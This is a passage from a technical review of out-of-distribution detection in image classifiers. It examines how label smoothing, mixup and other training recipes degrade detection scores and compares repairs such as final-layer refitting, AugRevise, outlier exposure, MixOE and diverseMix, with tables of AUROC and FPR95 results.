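The training recipe often made the most difference on extreme and synthetic OOD images, which ought to be easy to detect. Xiong and colleagues similarly found larger losses on far-OOD than on near-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information that would identify such simple images, while earlier layers retain it. This would help explain why GRAM, which uses the earlier layers, does comparatively well on them.

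### Specialised and steady scores

ReAct and SCALE do very well on the plain model but lose much of their advantage on more accurate ones. Krumpl and colleagues think such scores are too closely adapted to plainly trained networks, on which researchers usually develop and test them. ASH, DICE and the gradient-based score GradNorm also get their best or nearly best results on the plain model.

GRAM and fDBD, which measures distances to the boundaries between classes, are steadier. Averaged over the models, GRAM scores 1.7 points lower than on the plain model, and fDBD scores 2.2 points lower. Both depend less on the absolute size of the network's responses, which modern training recipes change.

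SCALE nevertheless has the best average rank of the 21 scores. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the scores on each model, where 1 is best, and averaged the ranks. SCALE averaged 5.15 and GRAM 6.54. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and SCALE's is wider.

The composition of the test probably favours SCALE. Half of the 56 models, including the plain one, have an average AUROC within two points of the plain model's, so a score that works well with plain training has many chances to rank high. Ranks also ignore how far one score falls behind another. A score that comes first by half a point on nine models and tenth on another, 20 points behind, still has an average rank of 1.9.

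The average rank shows which score to choose for a network picked at random from this collection. Someone who knows the network was trained with CutMix needs the results for CutMix networks instead.

### Compressed features and overlapping logits

Krumpl and colleagues examined the internal features of four of the networks to see what the recipes change. The first three rows of the next table are calculated from the feature vectors of ImageNet test images, with the values converted here so that the plain model equals 1. The other two rows give FPR95 for ImageNet against iNaturalist.

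| Measurement | Plain | Mixup | CutMix | Newer torchvision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the features | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average length of the feature vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| FPR95 by max logit | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| FPR95 by ReAct | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |

They call this a progressive compression of the features, but much of it is a change of scale. If mixup shrank every feature vector to 0.76 of its length, the variance would fall to 0.76², or 0.58, of its original value, which is almost exactly what was measured. Shrinking all features equally would barely affect detection, so the lower variance and shorter length can't explain the losses in detection by themselves.

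The effective number of dimensions doesn't depend on scale. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along each principal direction of the features, the usual formula for this quantity, the participation ratio, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

This number equals 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Mixup and CutMix reduce it somewhat, but the newer torchvision recipe doubles it. The model trained with that recipe has the worst detection of the four, so a narrower spread of directions can't be the general cause either. The share of its feature values that are near zero is also about a hundred times as large as in the plain model.

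The max logit results show the harm more directly. In the plain model, the largest logits for ImageNet photographs are clearly separated from those for iNaturalist photographs. With mixup, CutMix and the newer torchvision recipe, the two distributions become narrower and overlap more, as expected if the logits shrink unevenly.

ReAct loses its advantage because the soft-label recipes gradually change the pattern of feature responses it relies on. In a plain network, familiar images produce a nearly constant average response in each feature, while the responses to OOD images are lower on average but vary more. Cutting off high values therefore reduces the scores of OOD images more than those of familiar ones. ReAct still beats max logit on the mixup and CutMix models, but it is 11 points worse on the newer torchvision model. Four networks are too few to show which change in the features is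 responsible.

### Transformers and the choice of score

Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16 vision transformers, each trained only on ImageNet-1K but with a different method. Higher accuracy again did not improve average detection. Nearest-neighbour distance, GRAM and a version of the Mahalanobis distance still performed comparatively well, but scores that reshape the features lost much of their performance.

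This seems to conflict with Galil, whose best detectors were vision transformers. Different detection scores may explain part of the disagreement, since Galil's correlation between accuracy and detection is for the softmax probability, according to Krumpl and colleagues. Pretraining may also explain some of it, because the transformer that Vaze and colleagues tested had seen categories from their "unknown" sets before it was trained on the known classes. Four transformers are also too few to establish a trend, especially as their training methods differ.

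Krumpl and colleagues consider the scores that lead established benchmarks a reliable choice for a plainly trained network. For a network trained with strong regularisation, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or GRAM. In other cases, they advise testing several scores on the network itself.

The advice about GRAM may not hold for networks other than ResNets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that GRAM was the best score overall in their experiments with wrong labels, but its good results came from ResNet-18. On their small transformer and on MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, GRAM's AUROC was often below 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

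## What refitting the final layer repairs

The final layer turns a network's features into logits, so soft labels could harm detection by degrading that layer, the features it receives, or both. If only the final layer is degraded, someone with a trained model can train a new final layer and keep the rest of the network. This takes little compute, since the final layer of ResNet-50 holds about 2 million of the network's 25.6 million weights. Improving the features would require retraining the rest of the network.

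### Eight scores on the two ResNet-50 releases

Detection scores use different parts of the network, so comparing them gives a first indication of where the damage is. Xiong and colleagues applied several to torchvision's older and newer ResNet-50. The AUROC values average near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Detection score | What it uses | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | All logits | 82.68 | 52.88 |
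| ASH | Logits from pruned features | 83.97 | 53.53 |
| ViM | Logits and leftover features | 82.38 | 57.01 |
| NNGuide | Energy and similar training images | 86.68 | 65.77 |
| Max logit | Largest logit | 83.02 | 72.84 |
| Maximum softmax probability | Largest probability | 80.63 | 77.01 |
| GEN | Many probabilities | 83.31 | 82.46 |
| Nearest neighbour | Features only | 80.64 | 79.91 |

The older network's ASH result is about three points below the one in OpenOOD v1.5, perhaps because the settings differ, but this gap is small compared with a loss of 30 points.

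The newer network's logits still contain most of the information a detector needs, but some scores extract it much better than others. GEN depends entirely on the logits and loses less than a point. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't use the final layer and also loses less than a point. Its result alone suggests that the layer is at fault, but GEN's result shows that not every score based on logits fails.

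GEN stands for generalised entropy. It takes the $M$ largest softmax probabilities and computes

$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k^{\gamma}\,(1-p_k)^{\gamma} ,$$

where the exponent $\gamma$ is usually small. With an exponent of 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.0001 adds 0.40 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.63. Classes that the network considers very unlikely therefore still count, and the score depends heavily on how the network divides the remaining probability among them. If soft labels lower the top probability on every image, GEN can still tell a photograph with two plausible classes from one with fifty.

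Energy's collapse is harder to explain, because energy and max logit usually agree closely. They differ by 0.3 points on the older network and by 20 on the newer one. For a single image, energy exceeds max logit by the negative logarithm of the top probability. This gap is close to zero when the top probability is close to 1, but in the newer network that probability is usually lower. Krumpl and colleagues measured a calibration error of 41% at an accuracy of 81%. If underconfidence accounts for all of that error, the average top probability on familiar images is only about 40%.

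An invented example shows how this can reverse the order of two images. An ID photograph has a largest logit of 7, and the exponentials of its other 999 logits add up to 1,000. An OOD photograph has a largest logit of 6, but its other logits are more spread out, and their exponentials add up to 1,800. Max logit ranks the two correctly. Their energy scores are 7.65 and 7.70, so energy ranks the OOD photograph as more familiar. In a plain network with largest logits of 20 and 15, the other classes would add almost nothing to the energy scores. This effect probably explains much of energy's loss, though Xiong and colleagues did not test it. ASH and ViM also include an energy term, and their losses are similar.

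Other networks show the same contrast. On RegNet, GEN falls by 0.9 points between the two releases, while NNGuide falls from 87.09% to 42.82%, which is worse than guessing. On MobileNetV2, GEN falls by 1.6 points and energy by 10. Krumpl and colleagues likewise found a negligible decline for GEN among their more accurate models. But in the ImageNet-200 experiments, label smoothing lowered GEN's AUROC from 87.49% to 85.41%, and mixup with CutMix lowered it to 86.09%. Those losses are about 70% as large as max logit's.

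### Training a new layer on old features

Xiong and colleagues' repair, AugDelete (short for augmentation deletion), changes only the final layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$:

1. The program passes each training image through the network once, without augmentation, and stores its feature vector $f$.
2. It takes a batch of stored vectors and computes the logits $v = Wf + b$.
3. It compares the softmax of these logits with the images' one-hot labels, using ordinary cross-entropy.
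4. It adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss and goes on to the next batch.

Refitting starts from the existing final layer and trains it for 15 epochs on stored features. Once these features are stored, no image has to pass through the network again. For ImageNet-1K, they are about 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, which take up roughly 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

Refitting the final layer with one-hot labels removes the limit that label smoothing places on the gap between logits. The new layer can then give a clear photograph a much higher maximum logit than an ambiguous one, but it cannot recover distinctions that the features no longer contain.

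AugDelete needs only part of the labelled training set. Xiong and colleagues varied how much of it they used for a ResNet and for Swin-T, a transformer. Using 10% brought a large improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 20% to 30%, which is roughly 260,000 to 380,000 images for ImageNet-1K.

### The refit as a test of the features

If soft labels had damaged only the final layer, a new layer trained on hard labels should bring every score back to the level of the older release. The next table gives the results for the newer ResNet-50:

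| Detection score | AUROC after refitting | Difference from older release |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.61 | +0.98 |
| ViM | 83.10 | +0.72 |
| Max logit | 83.08 | +0.06 |
| GEN | 83.10 | −0.21 |
| Nearest neighbour | 79.91 | −0.73 |
| Energy | 81.83 | −0.85 |
| ASH | 81.70 | −2.27 |
| NNGuide | 77.54 | −9.14 |

Refitting only the final layer raises energy by 29 points and returns max logit to its level on the older network. Most of the damage to these scores was therefore in the final layer. The network's accuracy falls only from 80.92% to 80.31%, so it stays about four percentage points more accurate than the older network.

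With max logit as the score, the refitted network matches the older one only on average. It is 2.2 points better on near-OOD images and 2.1 points worse on far-OOD images. Refitting lowers FPR95 from 85% to 63%, but the older network reaches 53%. Most of that gap comes from far-OOD images, of which the refitted network accepts 56% and the older one 38%.

The NNGuide results are the clearest sign that something is wrong with the features. NNGuide's guidance term, based on similar training images, raises AUROC by 4.0 points over energy alone in the older network but lowers it by 4.3 points in the refitted one. Both final layers were trained on hard labels, so the difference most likely comes from the feature vectors, which Krumpl and colleagues found to be shorter and much sparser in the newer network.

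Energy and nearest-neighbour distance each work nearly as well as before and only their combination fails, so the NNGuide result doesn't identify what is wrong. It also doesn't measure the damage exactly. If refitting restores performance, the old layer was at fault, but a partial recovery could also mean that 15 epochs on a single view of each image did not find the best layer.

### Other architectures

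Xiong and colleagues refitted seven more torchvision networks. The table gives AUROC by max logit and the change in accuracy from refitting, in percentage points. The comparison includes no older release of the last three networks.

| Network | Older | Newer | Newer, refitted | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 80.35 | 77.32 | 79.54 | −1.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 | −0.61 |
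| ResNeXt-50 | 83.93 | 75.67 | 84.46 | −0.30 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 83.86 | 67.44 | 80.26 | −0.19 |
| RegNet | 83.36 | 75.27 | 82.27 | −0.10 |
| ConvNeXt | – | 80.51 | 84.15 | −0.61 |
| Swin-T | – | 80.23 | 85.99 | −0.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | 75.92 | 85.85 | −0.14 |

Refitting the final layer improved detection in all eight networks. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 caught up with their older releases, while the other three remained 0.8 to 3.6 points below theirs. Wide ResNet-50, which had lost the most, also gained the most, at almost 13 points. MobileNetV2 is a poor candidate for refitting because the refitted network detects out-of-distribution inputs less well than the older release and classifies less accurately (70.24% compared with 71.91%).

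The two transformers ended with the highest AUROC in the table. Without older versions to compare, we can't tell how much soft labels had lowered their AUROC, but ViT-B/16's ten-point gain shows that its features were much better than its max logit score had indicated.

A ResNet-50 from timm, another public model library, responded even better to refitting. Its AUROC rose from 82.43% to 88.14% by max logit and from 81.81% to 89.60% by energy, well above the older torchvision network's. NNGuide, at 86.11%, again did worse than energy alone. Xiong and colleagues call the timm results preliminary and don't report the accuracy after refitting. Evidently, an elaborate training recipe can produce features that are good for detection even when scores from the original final layer don't show it.

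### One technique at a time

Xiong and colleagues also refitted the ResNet-18 networks that they had trained with one technique at a time, which makes it possible to compare the techniques' effects on the features. The plain network serves as a control, since it should gain nothing from a second round of plain training. Each cell gives AUROC by max logit before and after refitting:

| Training | ImageNet-200 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
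|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.01 → 86.72 | 89.31 → 89.71 | 80.36 → 80.61 |
| Label smoothing | 84.00 → 84.86 | 84.09 → 91.23 | 79.40 → 80.24 |
| Mild mixup and CutMix | 85.09 → 85.80 | 86.64 → 91.09 | 75.13 → 79.14 |
| Random erasing | 86.76 → 86.88 | 90.23 → 90.81 | 81.64 → 81.94 |
| TrivialAugment | 86.79 → 86.91 | 93.72 → 93.74 | 82.42 → 82.22 |
| Full newer recipe | 81.96 → 86.35 | 89.14 → 93.72 | 75.42 → 80.09 |

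Refitting the plain network changes its AUROC by 0.4 points or less, so the larger gains in the other rows come from removing the effect of soft labels, not from extra training. Refitting also has little effect on networks trained with random erasing or TrivialAugment, as expected, since neither technique changes the labels.

On ImageNet-200, label smoothing initially lowers the detection score by 3.0 points. Refitting the final layer of both networks narrows the gap to 1.9 points. By this measure, more than half of the drop from label smoothing is due to the features, as is about half of the smaller drop from mixup with CutMix.

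The full recipe is an exception to this pattern, because it loses more AUROC at first, 5.1 points, but is only 0.4 points behind the plain network after refitting. Longer training may explain some of this, since a version trained for 100 epochs instead of 200 reaches 85.57% after refitting. The other parts of the recipe may also improve the features enough to offset the harm from soft labels. Adding random erasing and TrivialAugment to label smoothing and mixup raises the refitted AUROC from 84.96% to 85.82%.

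On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the networks trained with soft labels are about 1.5 points better than the plain one after all are refitted. Refitting lowers the smoothed network's FPR95 from 94% to 40% on near-OOD images and from 85% to 27% on far-OOD ones. Here soft labels damaged only the final layer, and the features behind it had become slightly better for detection. It is unclear which CIFAR-10 results belong to label smoothing and which to mixup, but that doesn't matter here because both networks end near 91%. The CIFAR-100 results lie in between, as refitting almost fully repairs the network trained with label smoothing but leaves the mixup network 1.5 points behind.

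### Nearest neighbours under each augmentation

The nearest-neighbour score offers a check on these results because it never uses the final layer. Xiong and colleagues report the following AUROC values for the same networks:

| Training | ImageNet-200 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.54 | 91.80 | 81.29 |
| Label smoothing | 86.26 | 91.58 | 80.04 |
| Mild mixup | 86.12 | – | – |
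| CutMix | 85.15 | – | – |
| Mild mixup and CutMix | 85.58 | 92.96 | 81.04 |
| Random erasing | 85.78 | 92.63 | 81.89 |
| TrivialAugment | 85.75 | 93.79 | 82.76 |
| Full newer recipe | 86.62 | 94.98 | 80.85 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup with CutMix improves nearest-neighbour detection by 1.2 points, and the full recipe improves it by 3.2. The refitted networks' max logit scores are also higher than the plain network's. On ImageNet-200, each technique used alone slightly worsens nearest-neighbour detection, and the full recipe leaves it almost unchanged.

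On ImageNet-200, label smoothing lowers detection performance by only 0.3 points with the nearest-neighbour score, but by 1.9 points after refitting the final layer. The nearest-neighbour score usually doesn't depend on the length of the feature vectors, so it can fail to reflect a change in how strongly the network responds to familiar and unfamiliar images. A small loss with this score therefore does not prove that the features are intact for every purpose.

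*Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* hypothesizes that smoothing draws the features of training images together, more strongly within a class than between classes. This might even help a nearest-neighbour detector, because new ID images would also move closer to the training images, and OOD images would do so less.

Unequal shrinkage also explains the harm to max logit. ID images start with the larger logit, so the gap narrows when the logit shrinks more for ID images than for OOD images. The same imbalance widens the gap in distances, because ID images start with the smaller distance. Suppose an ID image lies at a distance of 4 from its nearest training image and an OOD image at 5. If these distances shrink by 40% and 15% respectively, they become 2.4 and 4.25, and the two images are easier to separate.

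The paper's experiments mostly support the hypothesis. Smoothing improved detection in 26 of 31 combinations of training and test data. When the network was trained on house numbers and had to detect CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, smoothing raised AUROC from 72.2% to 85.5%. Smoothing helped in only four of the seven combinations with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The networks were small and trained for at most 20 epochs, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 could barely separate it from CIFAR-100 (AUROC was 57.3% without smoothing and 59.8% with it).

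Xiong and colleagues also used a different detector, which took raw distances, without scaling the vectors to length one, and averaged them over several layers. If smoothing helps partly by pulling all vectors towards a common centre, scaling them could remove some of that benefit. These differences may explain why the ResNet-18 networks show small losses instead of gains.

### Retraining the whole network

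If some of the damage is in the features, fine-tuning the entire network on hard labels might seem the better repair. Xiong and colleagues tried this for 15 epochs, the same length as the refit, and compared max logit results:

| Network | Part retrained | AUROC | FPR95, far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Final layer | 83.08 | 56.18 | 80.31 |
| ResNet-50 | Whole network | 83.73 | 45.45 | 80.08 |
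| Swin-T | Final layer | 85.99 | 37.79 | 81.30 |
| Swin-T | Whole network | 82.50 | 51.26 | 80.45 |

For Swin-T, retraining everything was worse in every respect. For ResNet-50, it raised AUROC by 0.6 points, lowered accuracy by 0.2 and lowered FPR95 on far-OOD images by almost 11. Xiong and colleagues describe the gains as marginal or absent, which is fair for AUROC but not for FPR95.

They suggest that training without any augmentation harms the features that the original recipe produced. Augmentation also made those features accurate, so plain fine-tuning may remove some of the benefit along with the damage. Fine-tuning also takes much longer than refitting, because every image must pass through the whole network in every epoch. Their other method, AugRevise, changes the training itself.

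### Working with a pretrained model

Someone who has only a pretrained network can switch to a different detection score without any training. GEN needs no training images, and without refitting it reaches 82.46% on the newer ResNet-50, within 0.7 points of the best result after refitting. Nearest-neighbour distance is similarly stable but requires the stored features of the training images. Normalising the logits could also help, though so far its benefits have been in detecting errors.

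Refitting is more worthwhile for the transformers. Xiong and colleagues tried six scores on each before refitting, and the best reached 81.5% on Swin-T and 82.5% on ViT-B/16. After refitting, max logit reached about 86%. They did not report GEN for the transformers, so refitting's advantage over the best simple alternative could be smaller than these figures suggest.

A user who wants to avoid any loss of accuracy can keep both final layers, using the old one to choose the class and the new one to compute the detection score. Both layers use the same features, so the second adds only one matrix multiplication per image. This should work with any of the refitted networks, including MobileNetV2, where refitting lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

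Refitting requires labelled training data, and without it a different checkpoint may be the better choice. The older torchvision ResNet-50 reaches 86.68% with NNGuide, higher than any scoring method in the comparison reaches on the refitted newer one, but its accuracy is only 76.18%. The AugMix network in OpenOOD v1.5 is slightly more accurate, at 77.63%, and averages 89.1% with ASH. An application that needs the newer network's accuracy can also run an older network beside it only for detection, which roughly doubles the computation.

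## Training methods that keep both accuracy and detection

Refitting the final layer can't repair the features, and on ImageNet-200 the network trained with label smoothing still ended up almost two points behind the one trained without it. Avoiding that loss requires changing how the whole network is trained. Some methods keep mixup's blended images but control the scores those images receive, others use blended images as artificial outliers, and a few change the training targets or the form of the output.

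### AugRevise

AugRevise, the training method that Xiong and colleagues propose, keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment but drops label smoothing. Like RegMixup, it trains on clean and blended images together. It then adds a loss that compares the energy score of a clean image, $E$, with that of its blend, $E^{\text{mix}}$. With $m = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ for the weight of the dominant image, the added loss is

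$$L_{\text{sep}} = -(1-P_m)\log(1-P_v) - P_m \log P_v ,$$

$$P_v = \frac{e^{E^{\text{mix}}}}{e^{E} + e^{E^{\text{mix}}}}, \qquad P_m = \frac{m}{1+m} .$$

This is cross-entropy for a choice between two options, so it is lowest when $P_v = P_m$. Dividing each side by one minus itself gives $e^{E^{\text{mix}} - E} = m$, or

$$E - E^{\text{mix}} = \ln\frac{1}{m} .$$

The clean image's energy score should therefore exceed the blend's by 0.36 for a 70/30 blend and by 0.69 for an even one, the largest target gap. Xiong and colleagues describe the target as a ratio, with the clean image's largest logit $1/m$ times the blend's, but their formula sets the ratio of the exponentials, which fixes the difference between the scores. If a clean image has an energy score of 20, the ratio they describe would give an even blend a score of 10, but the formula gives it 19.3. The loss also rises again when the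 gap is too wide, so it doesn't push clean and blended images apart without limit.

The gap between the clean image and the blend is about twice as large for the max logit score as for the energy score. The max logit equals the energy score plus the logarithm of the top probability. If that probability is close to 1 for the clean image and close to $m$ for the blend, the blend's max logit falls by $\ln(1/m)$ more than its energy score does. For an even blend, the max logit is then about 1.39 lower than the clean image's.

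The separation loss can raise the overall level of the logits for clean images and lower it for blends. Its gradient for each logit is proportional to that class's probability, and the probabilities add up to one, so the gradients don't cancel out. Cross-entropy can't directly shift all of an image's logits together because its gradients across them add up to zero.

The clearest evidence for the separation loss is that it makes detection much less sensitive to mixing strength. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup's AUROC by max logit was 81.5% at a strength of 0.2 and 87.0% at 10. With the separation loss, Xiong and colleagues got 87.3% and 87.7% at the same strengths. At 10, the loss also cut FPR95 from 48.0% to 42.1%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 87.58% to 87.28%.

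The full method adds random erasing and TrivialAugment and ends by refitting the final layer on hard labels. The next table compares it with plain training, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. All AugRevise networks trained for 100 epochs, and the detection results are averages over near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Training | Accuracy | Max logit AUROC | Max logit FPR95 | Nearest-neighbour AUROC | NNGuide AUROC |
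|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain | 77.26 | 80.36 | 56.09 | 81.29 | 80.84 |
| CIFAR-100, AugRevise | 82.10 | 83.69 | 50.86 | 83.88 | 84.51 |
| ImageNet-200, plain | 86.37 | 87.01 | 46.90 | 86.54 | 87.83 |
| ImageNet-200, AugRevise | 87.67 | 87.88 | 41.72 | 87.00 | 89.31 |
| ImageNet-1K, plain | 76.18 | 83.02 | 53.02 | 80.64 | 86.68 |
| ImageNet-1K, AugRevise | 77.70 | 84.77 | 49.06 | 82.56 | 87.17 |

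AugRevise improves every figure in the table. NNGuide, which lost 16 points on the network trained with label smoothing, improves with AugRevise on all three datasets. Adding label smoothing to AugRevise on ImageNet-200 lowered AUROC from 87.88% to 87.17% and accuracy from 87.67% to 87.33%.

AugRevise also matches the accuracy of the newer torchvision recipe on the smaller datasets. After 200 epochs on ImageNet-200, both reached 88.1% accuracy, but AugRevise had a detection AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 82.0% for the newer recipe. It is unclear whether AugRevise can match the recipe's accuracy on ImageNet-1K. AugRevise reached 77.70% after 100 epochs, while the torchvision release reached 80.92% after 600, and Xiong and colleagues don't report results for AugRevise at 600 epochs.

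They fine-tuned all layers of the released ResNet-50 with AugRevise for ten epochs, which gave 79.86% accuracy and 84.6% AUROC, only 0.2 points below the AUROC of the network trained from scratch. Refitting just the final layer had given 80.31% accuracy and 83.1% AUROC. Compared with the refit, full fine-tuning raised AUROC by 1.5 points and lowered FPR95 from 63% to 54%, but accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Fine-tuning is a sensible choice for someone with the training images and enough computing power.

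The claim that AugRevise beats earlier training methods depends partly on which detection score is paired with each method. Xiong and colleagues pair AugMix with the maximum softmax probability, which gives an AUROC of 82.1% on ImageNet-1K. In OpenOOD v1.5, AugMix with ASH averages 89.1%, about two points above AugRevise with NNGuide, and the two networks' accuracies are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. On far-OOD images, AugRevise lowers NNGuide's AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 94.6% to 93.4%.

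AugRevise needs no outside images. Each training step processes both clean and blended images, so training probably takes about as long as with RegMixup, or roughly 1.5 times as long as plain training. All the results come from the group that designed the method.

### Outlier exposure

RegMixup and AugRevise use blends of known classes in place of unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure uses real pictures that belong to none of the known classes. With $u$ for the uniform target and $\beta$ for a weight, its loss is

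$$L_{\text{OE}} = L\big(y,\, p(x)\big) + \beta\, L\big(u,\, p(x_{\text{out}})\big) .$$

With ten classes, the second loss is lowest on an outlier, at $\ln 10$ or about 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. If the network gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the loss is 4.15. Familiar images keep their one-hot labels.

How well training with outliers works depends on which outliers are used. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* describes tests on four datasets, covering aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, each with 90 to 200 known classes and 12 to 55 classes held out as unknown. The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of web photographs. The researchers removed 491,000 photographs related to the four subjects, which left about 1.95 million.

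Outlier exposure made it much easier to detect pictures from the other three datasets, such as a car shown to a bird classifier, but it didn't help with held-out classes, such as an unseen species of bird. In a plot of the images' features, the web pictures surrounded the plainly different OOD images but missed much of the region near the known classes, where many of the unseen species lay.

### Blending known images with outliers

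MixOE, the method that *Mixture Outlier Exposure* proposes, fills that region by blending each known image with an outlier:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,u .$$

The loss on these blends replaces the second term of outlier exposure. For a classifier of 200 bird species, a blend of 70% bird and 30% outlier has a target of 0.7015 for the bird's species and 0.0015 for each of the other 199. When $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary outlier exposure. A second version pastes a rectangle from one image into the other, as CutMix does.

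The table gives the change, relative to a plain ResNet-50, in the share of OOD images that the detector rejects (100% minus FPR95). All three methods use the maximum softmax probability, and the MixOE results are for the pasting version.

| Known classes | Outlier exposure, other datasets | Outlier exposure, held-out classes | MixOE, other datasets | MixOE, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
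| Aircraft | +27.6 | −1.3 | +28.0 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.5 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | −1.0 | +23.2 | +4.3 |

MixOE was the only method in the comparison that improved detection of both kinds of OOD image on all four datasets, but detecting unseen species remained hard. On average across three choices of held-out bird species, MixOE rejected 27% of the held-out birds, compared with 22% for the plain network.

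MixOE also raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3 points. The paper suggests that blends close to the known classes act as extra training data, which helps when a class has only tens of images. The outliers also contribute, since blending only known images brought smaller gains.

Combining ordinary mixup or CutMix with outlier exposure lowered accuracy by up to 10% and, in some cases, made detection worse than with the plain network. The paper attributes this to manifold intrusion, because a blend of two bird images may have features similar to those of a web picture but a very different target.

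MixOE needs a large set of outlier images but little training, since it fine-tunes an already trained classifier for ten epochs. Its experiments used at most 70,000 of the available outliers.

### Making the outliers more varied

Another group has tested both methods on standard benchmarks. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, compared them with their own method, diverseMix, on ImageNet-200:

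| Training | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, softmax probability | 85.81 | 82.75 | 88.81 |
| Outlier exposure | 85.52 | 86.86 | 90.51 |
| MixOE | 86.35 | 83.42 | 90.62 |
| diverseMix | 85.95 | 86.36 | 91.35 |

MixOE again improved accuracy and both kinds of detection, but outlier exposure detected near-OOD images much better, reversing the result of the fine-grained tests. The choice of outliers probably explains this. Yao and colleagues used the 800 ImageNet-1K classes left over from ImageNet-200, and one of the two near-OOD test sets, SSB-hard, consists of other ImageNet categories. These outliers resemble the test images far more than the bird-free web photographs used in the fine-grained tests resemble an unseen bird. MixOE blends outliers with in-distribution images, which may be a disadvantage when the outliers are already close to the OOD inputs.

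MixOE also did worse than outlier exposure on the CIFAR datasets, where all six test sets clearly differ from the known classes. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was 73.1% for the plain network, 92.9% for MixOE and 94.9% for outlier exposure.

Yao and colleagues argue that the variety of outliers matters more than their number. Detection on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable when they used fewer outliers but kept all 1,000 categories, whereas every method got markedly worse when they kept the number of outliers fixed and reduced the number of categories.

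Collecting more categories is expensive, so diverseMix creates new outliers by blending existing ones with each other. It favours the outlier that the current network finds more familiar, because that is the one it has yet to learn to reject. For two outliers with scores $S_i$ and $S_j$, it computes

$$s_i = \frac{e^{S_i/T}}{e^{S_i/T} + e^{S_j/T}}, \qquad s_j = 1 - s_i ,$$

and draws the weight of outlier $i$ from $\text{Beta}(\alpha s_i, \alpha s_j)$, where $T$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The average of that distribution is $s_i$. If the scores are 7 and 5 and $T = 1$, the first outlier has an average weight of 88%.

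In the main version, the loss on familiar and blended images acts on the energy score:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \max\big(0,\, a - E(x)\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\, E(\tilde{x}_{\text{out}}) - b\big)^2 .$$

A familiar image adds to the energy loss only if its energy score is below $a$, and a blended outlier adds to it only if its score is above $b$. Familiar images, which diverseMix never blends, also have the usual cross-entropy loss with one-hot labels.

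"Provably" in the paper's title refers to an upper limit on the detector's error. One term in that limit is the largest error on real OOD data among all detectors that fit the training outliers as well as possible. Adding new kinds of outlier rules out some of those detectors, so the largest error among the rest can't increase. The argument shows that the limit doesn't get worse, but not how much it improves or whether the error itself falls. It also assumes that a blend of two outliers never looks like a known class.

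The experiments support this more directly. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 16.3% with the original outliers, 12.6% with ordinary mixup between outliers and 8.5% with diverseMix. About half the improvement therefore came from blending and half from choosing the weights. Altering the outliers with noise, blanked-out patches or colour changes gave 19% to 24%, worse than leaving them alone. This fits the argument about variety, because such alterations add no new content.

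On ImageNet-200, where the other 800 ImageNet classes already provide varied outliers, diverseMix beats outlier exposure by only 0.3 points of AUROC on average across all test sets. It does better on far-OOD images but half a point worse on near-OOD ones. The method would be most useful when the available outliers lack variety. Its results come from the group that proposed it.

### Blending many known images

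Choi and Na's Multiple Input Mixup makes outliers from the training images, so it needs no outside images. It averages five to ten training images, then changes the colours of the result, rotates it by up to 90 degrees and shifts it. It uses the outlier exposure loss with $\beta = 1$ and treats these blends as the outliers. The target for each blend is uniform across the classes, whereas ordinary mixup would favour the classes of the images in the blend.

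With the maximum softmax probability as the detection score, fine-tuning a 40-layer WideResNet for a single epoch raised AUROC from 91.3% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 88.0% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.95% to 74.41% on CIFAR-100. The 1.5-point drop on CIFAR-100 is more than "negligible", the paper's word for it, but the method takes the least compute of those here that change the features.

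The average gain on CIFAR-100 depends heavily on the test images. AUROC rose by an average of 13.7 points on the four cropped or resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. It rose by an average of 6.9 points on house numbers, textures and Places365, which OpenOOD v1.5 also uses, and by 0.2 on Places365 alone. Averaging ten unrelated pictures equally leaves only about a third of the contrast of a normal picture, because light and dark areas cancel out. The network may therefore learn to reject images for qualities such as low contrast, which would help more on some test sets than on others.

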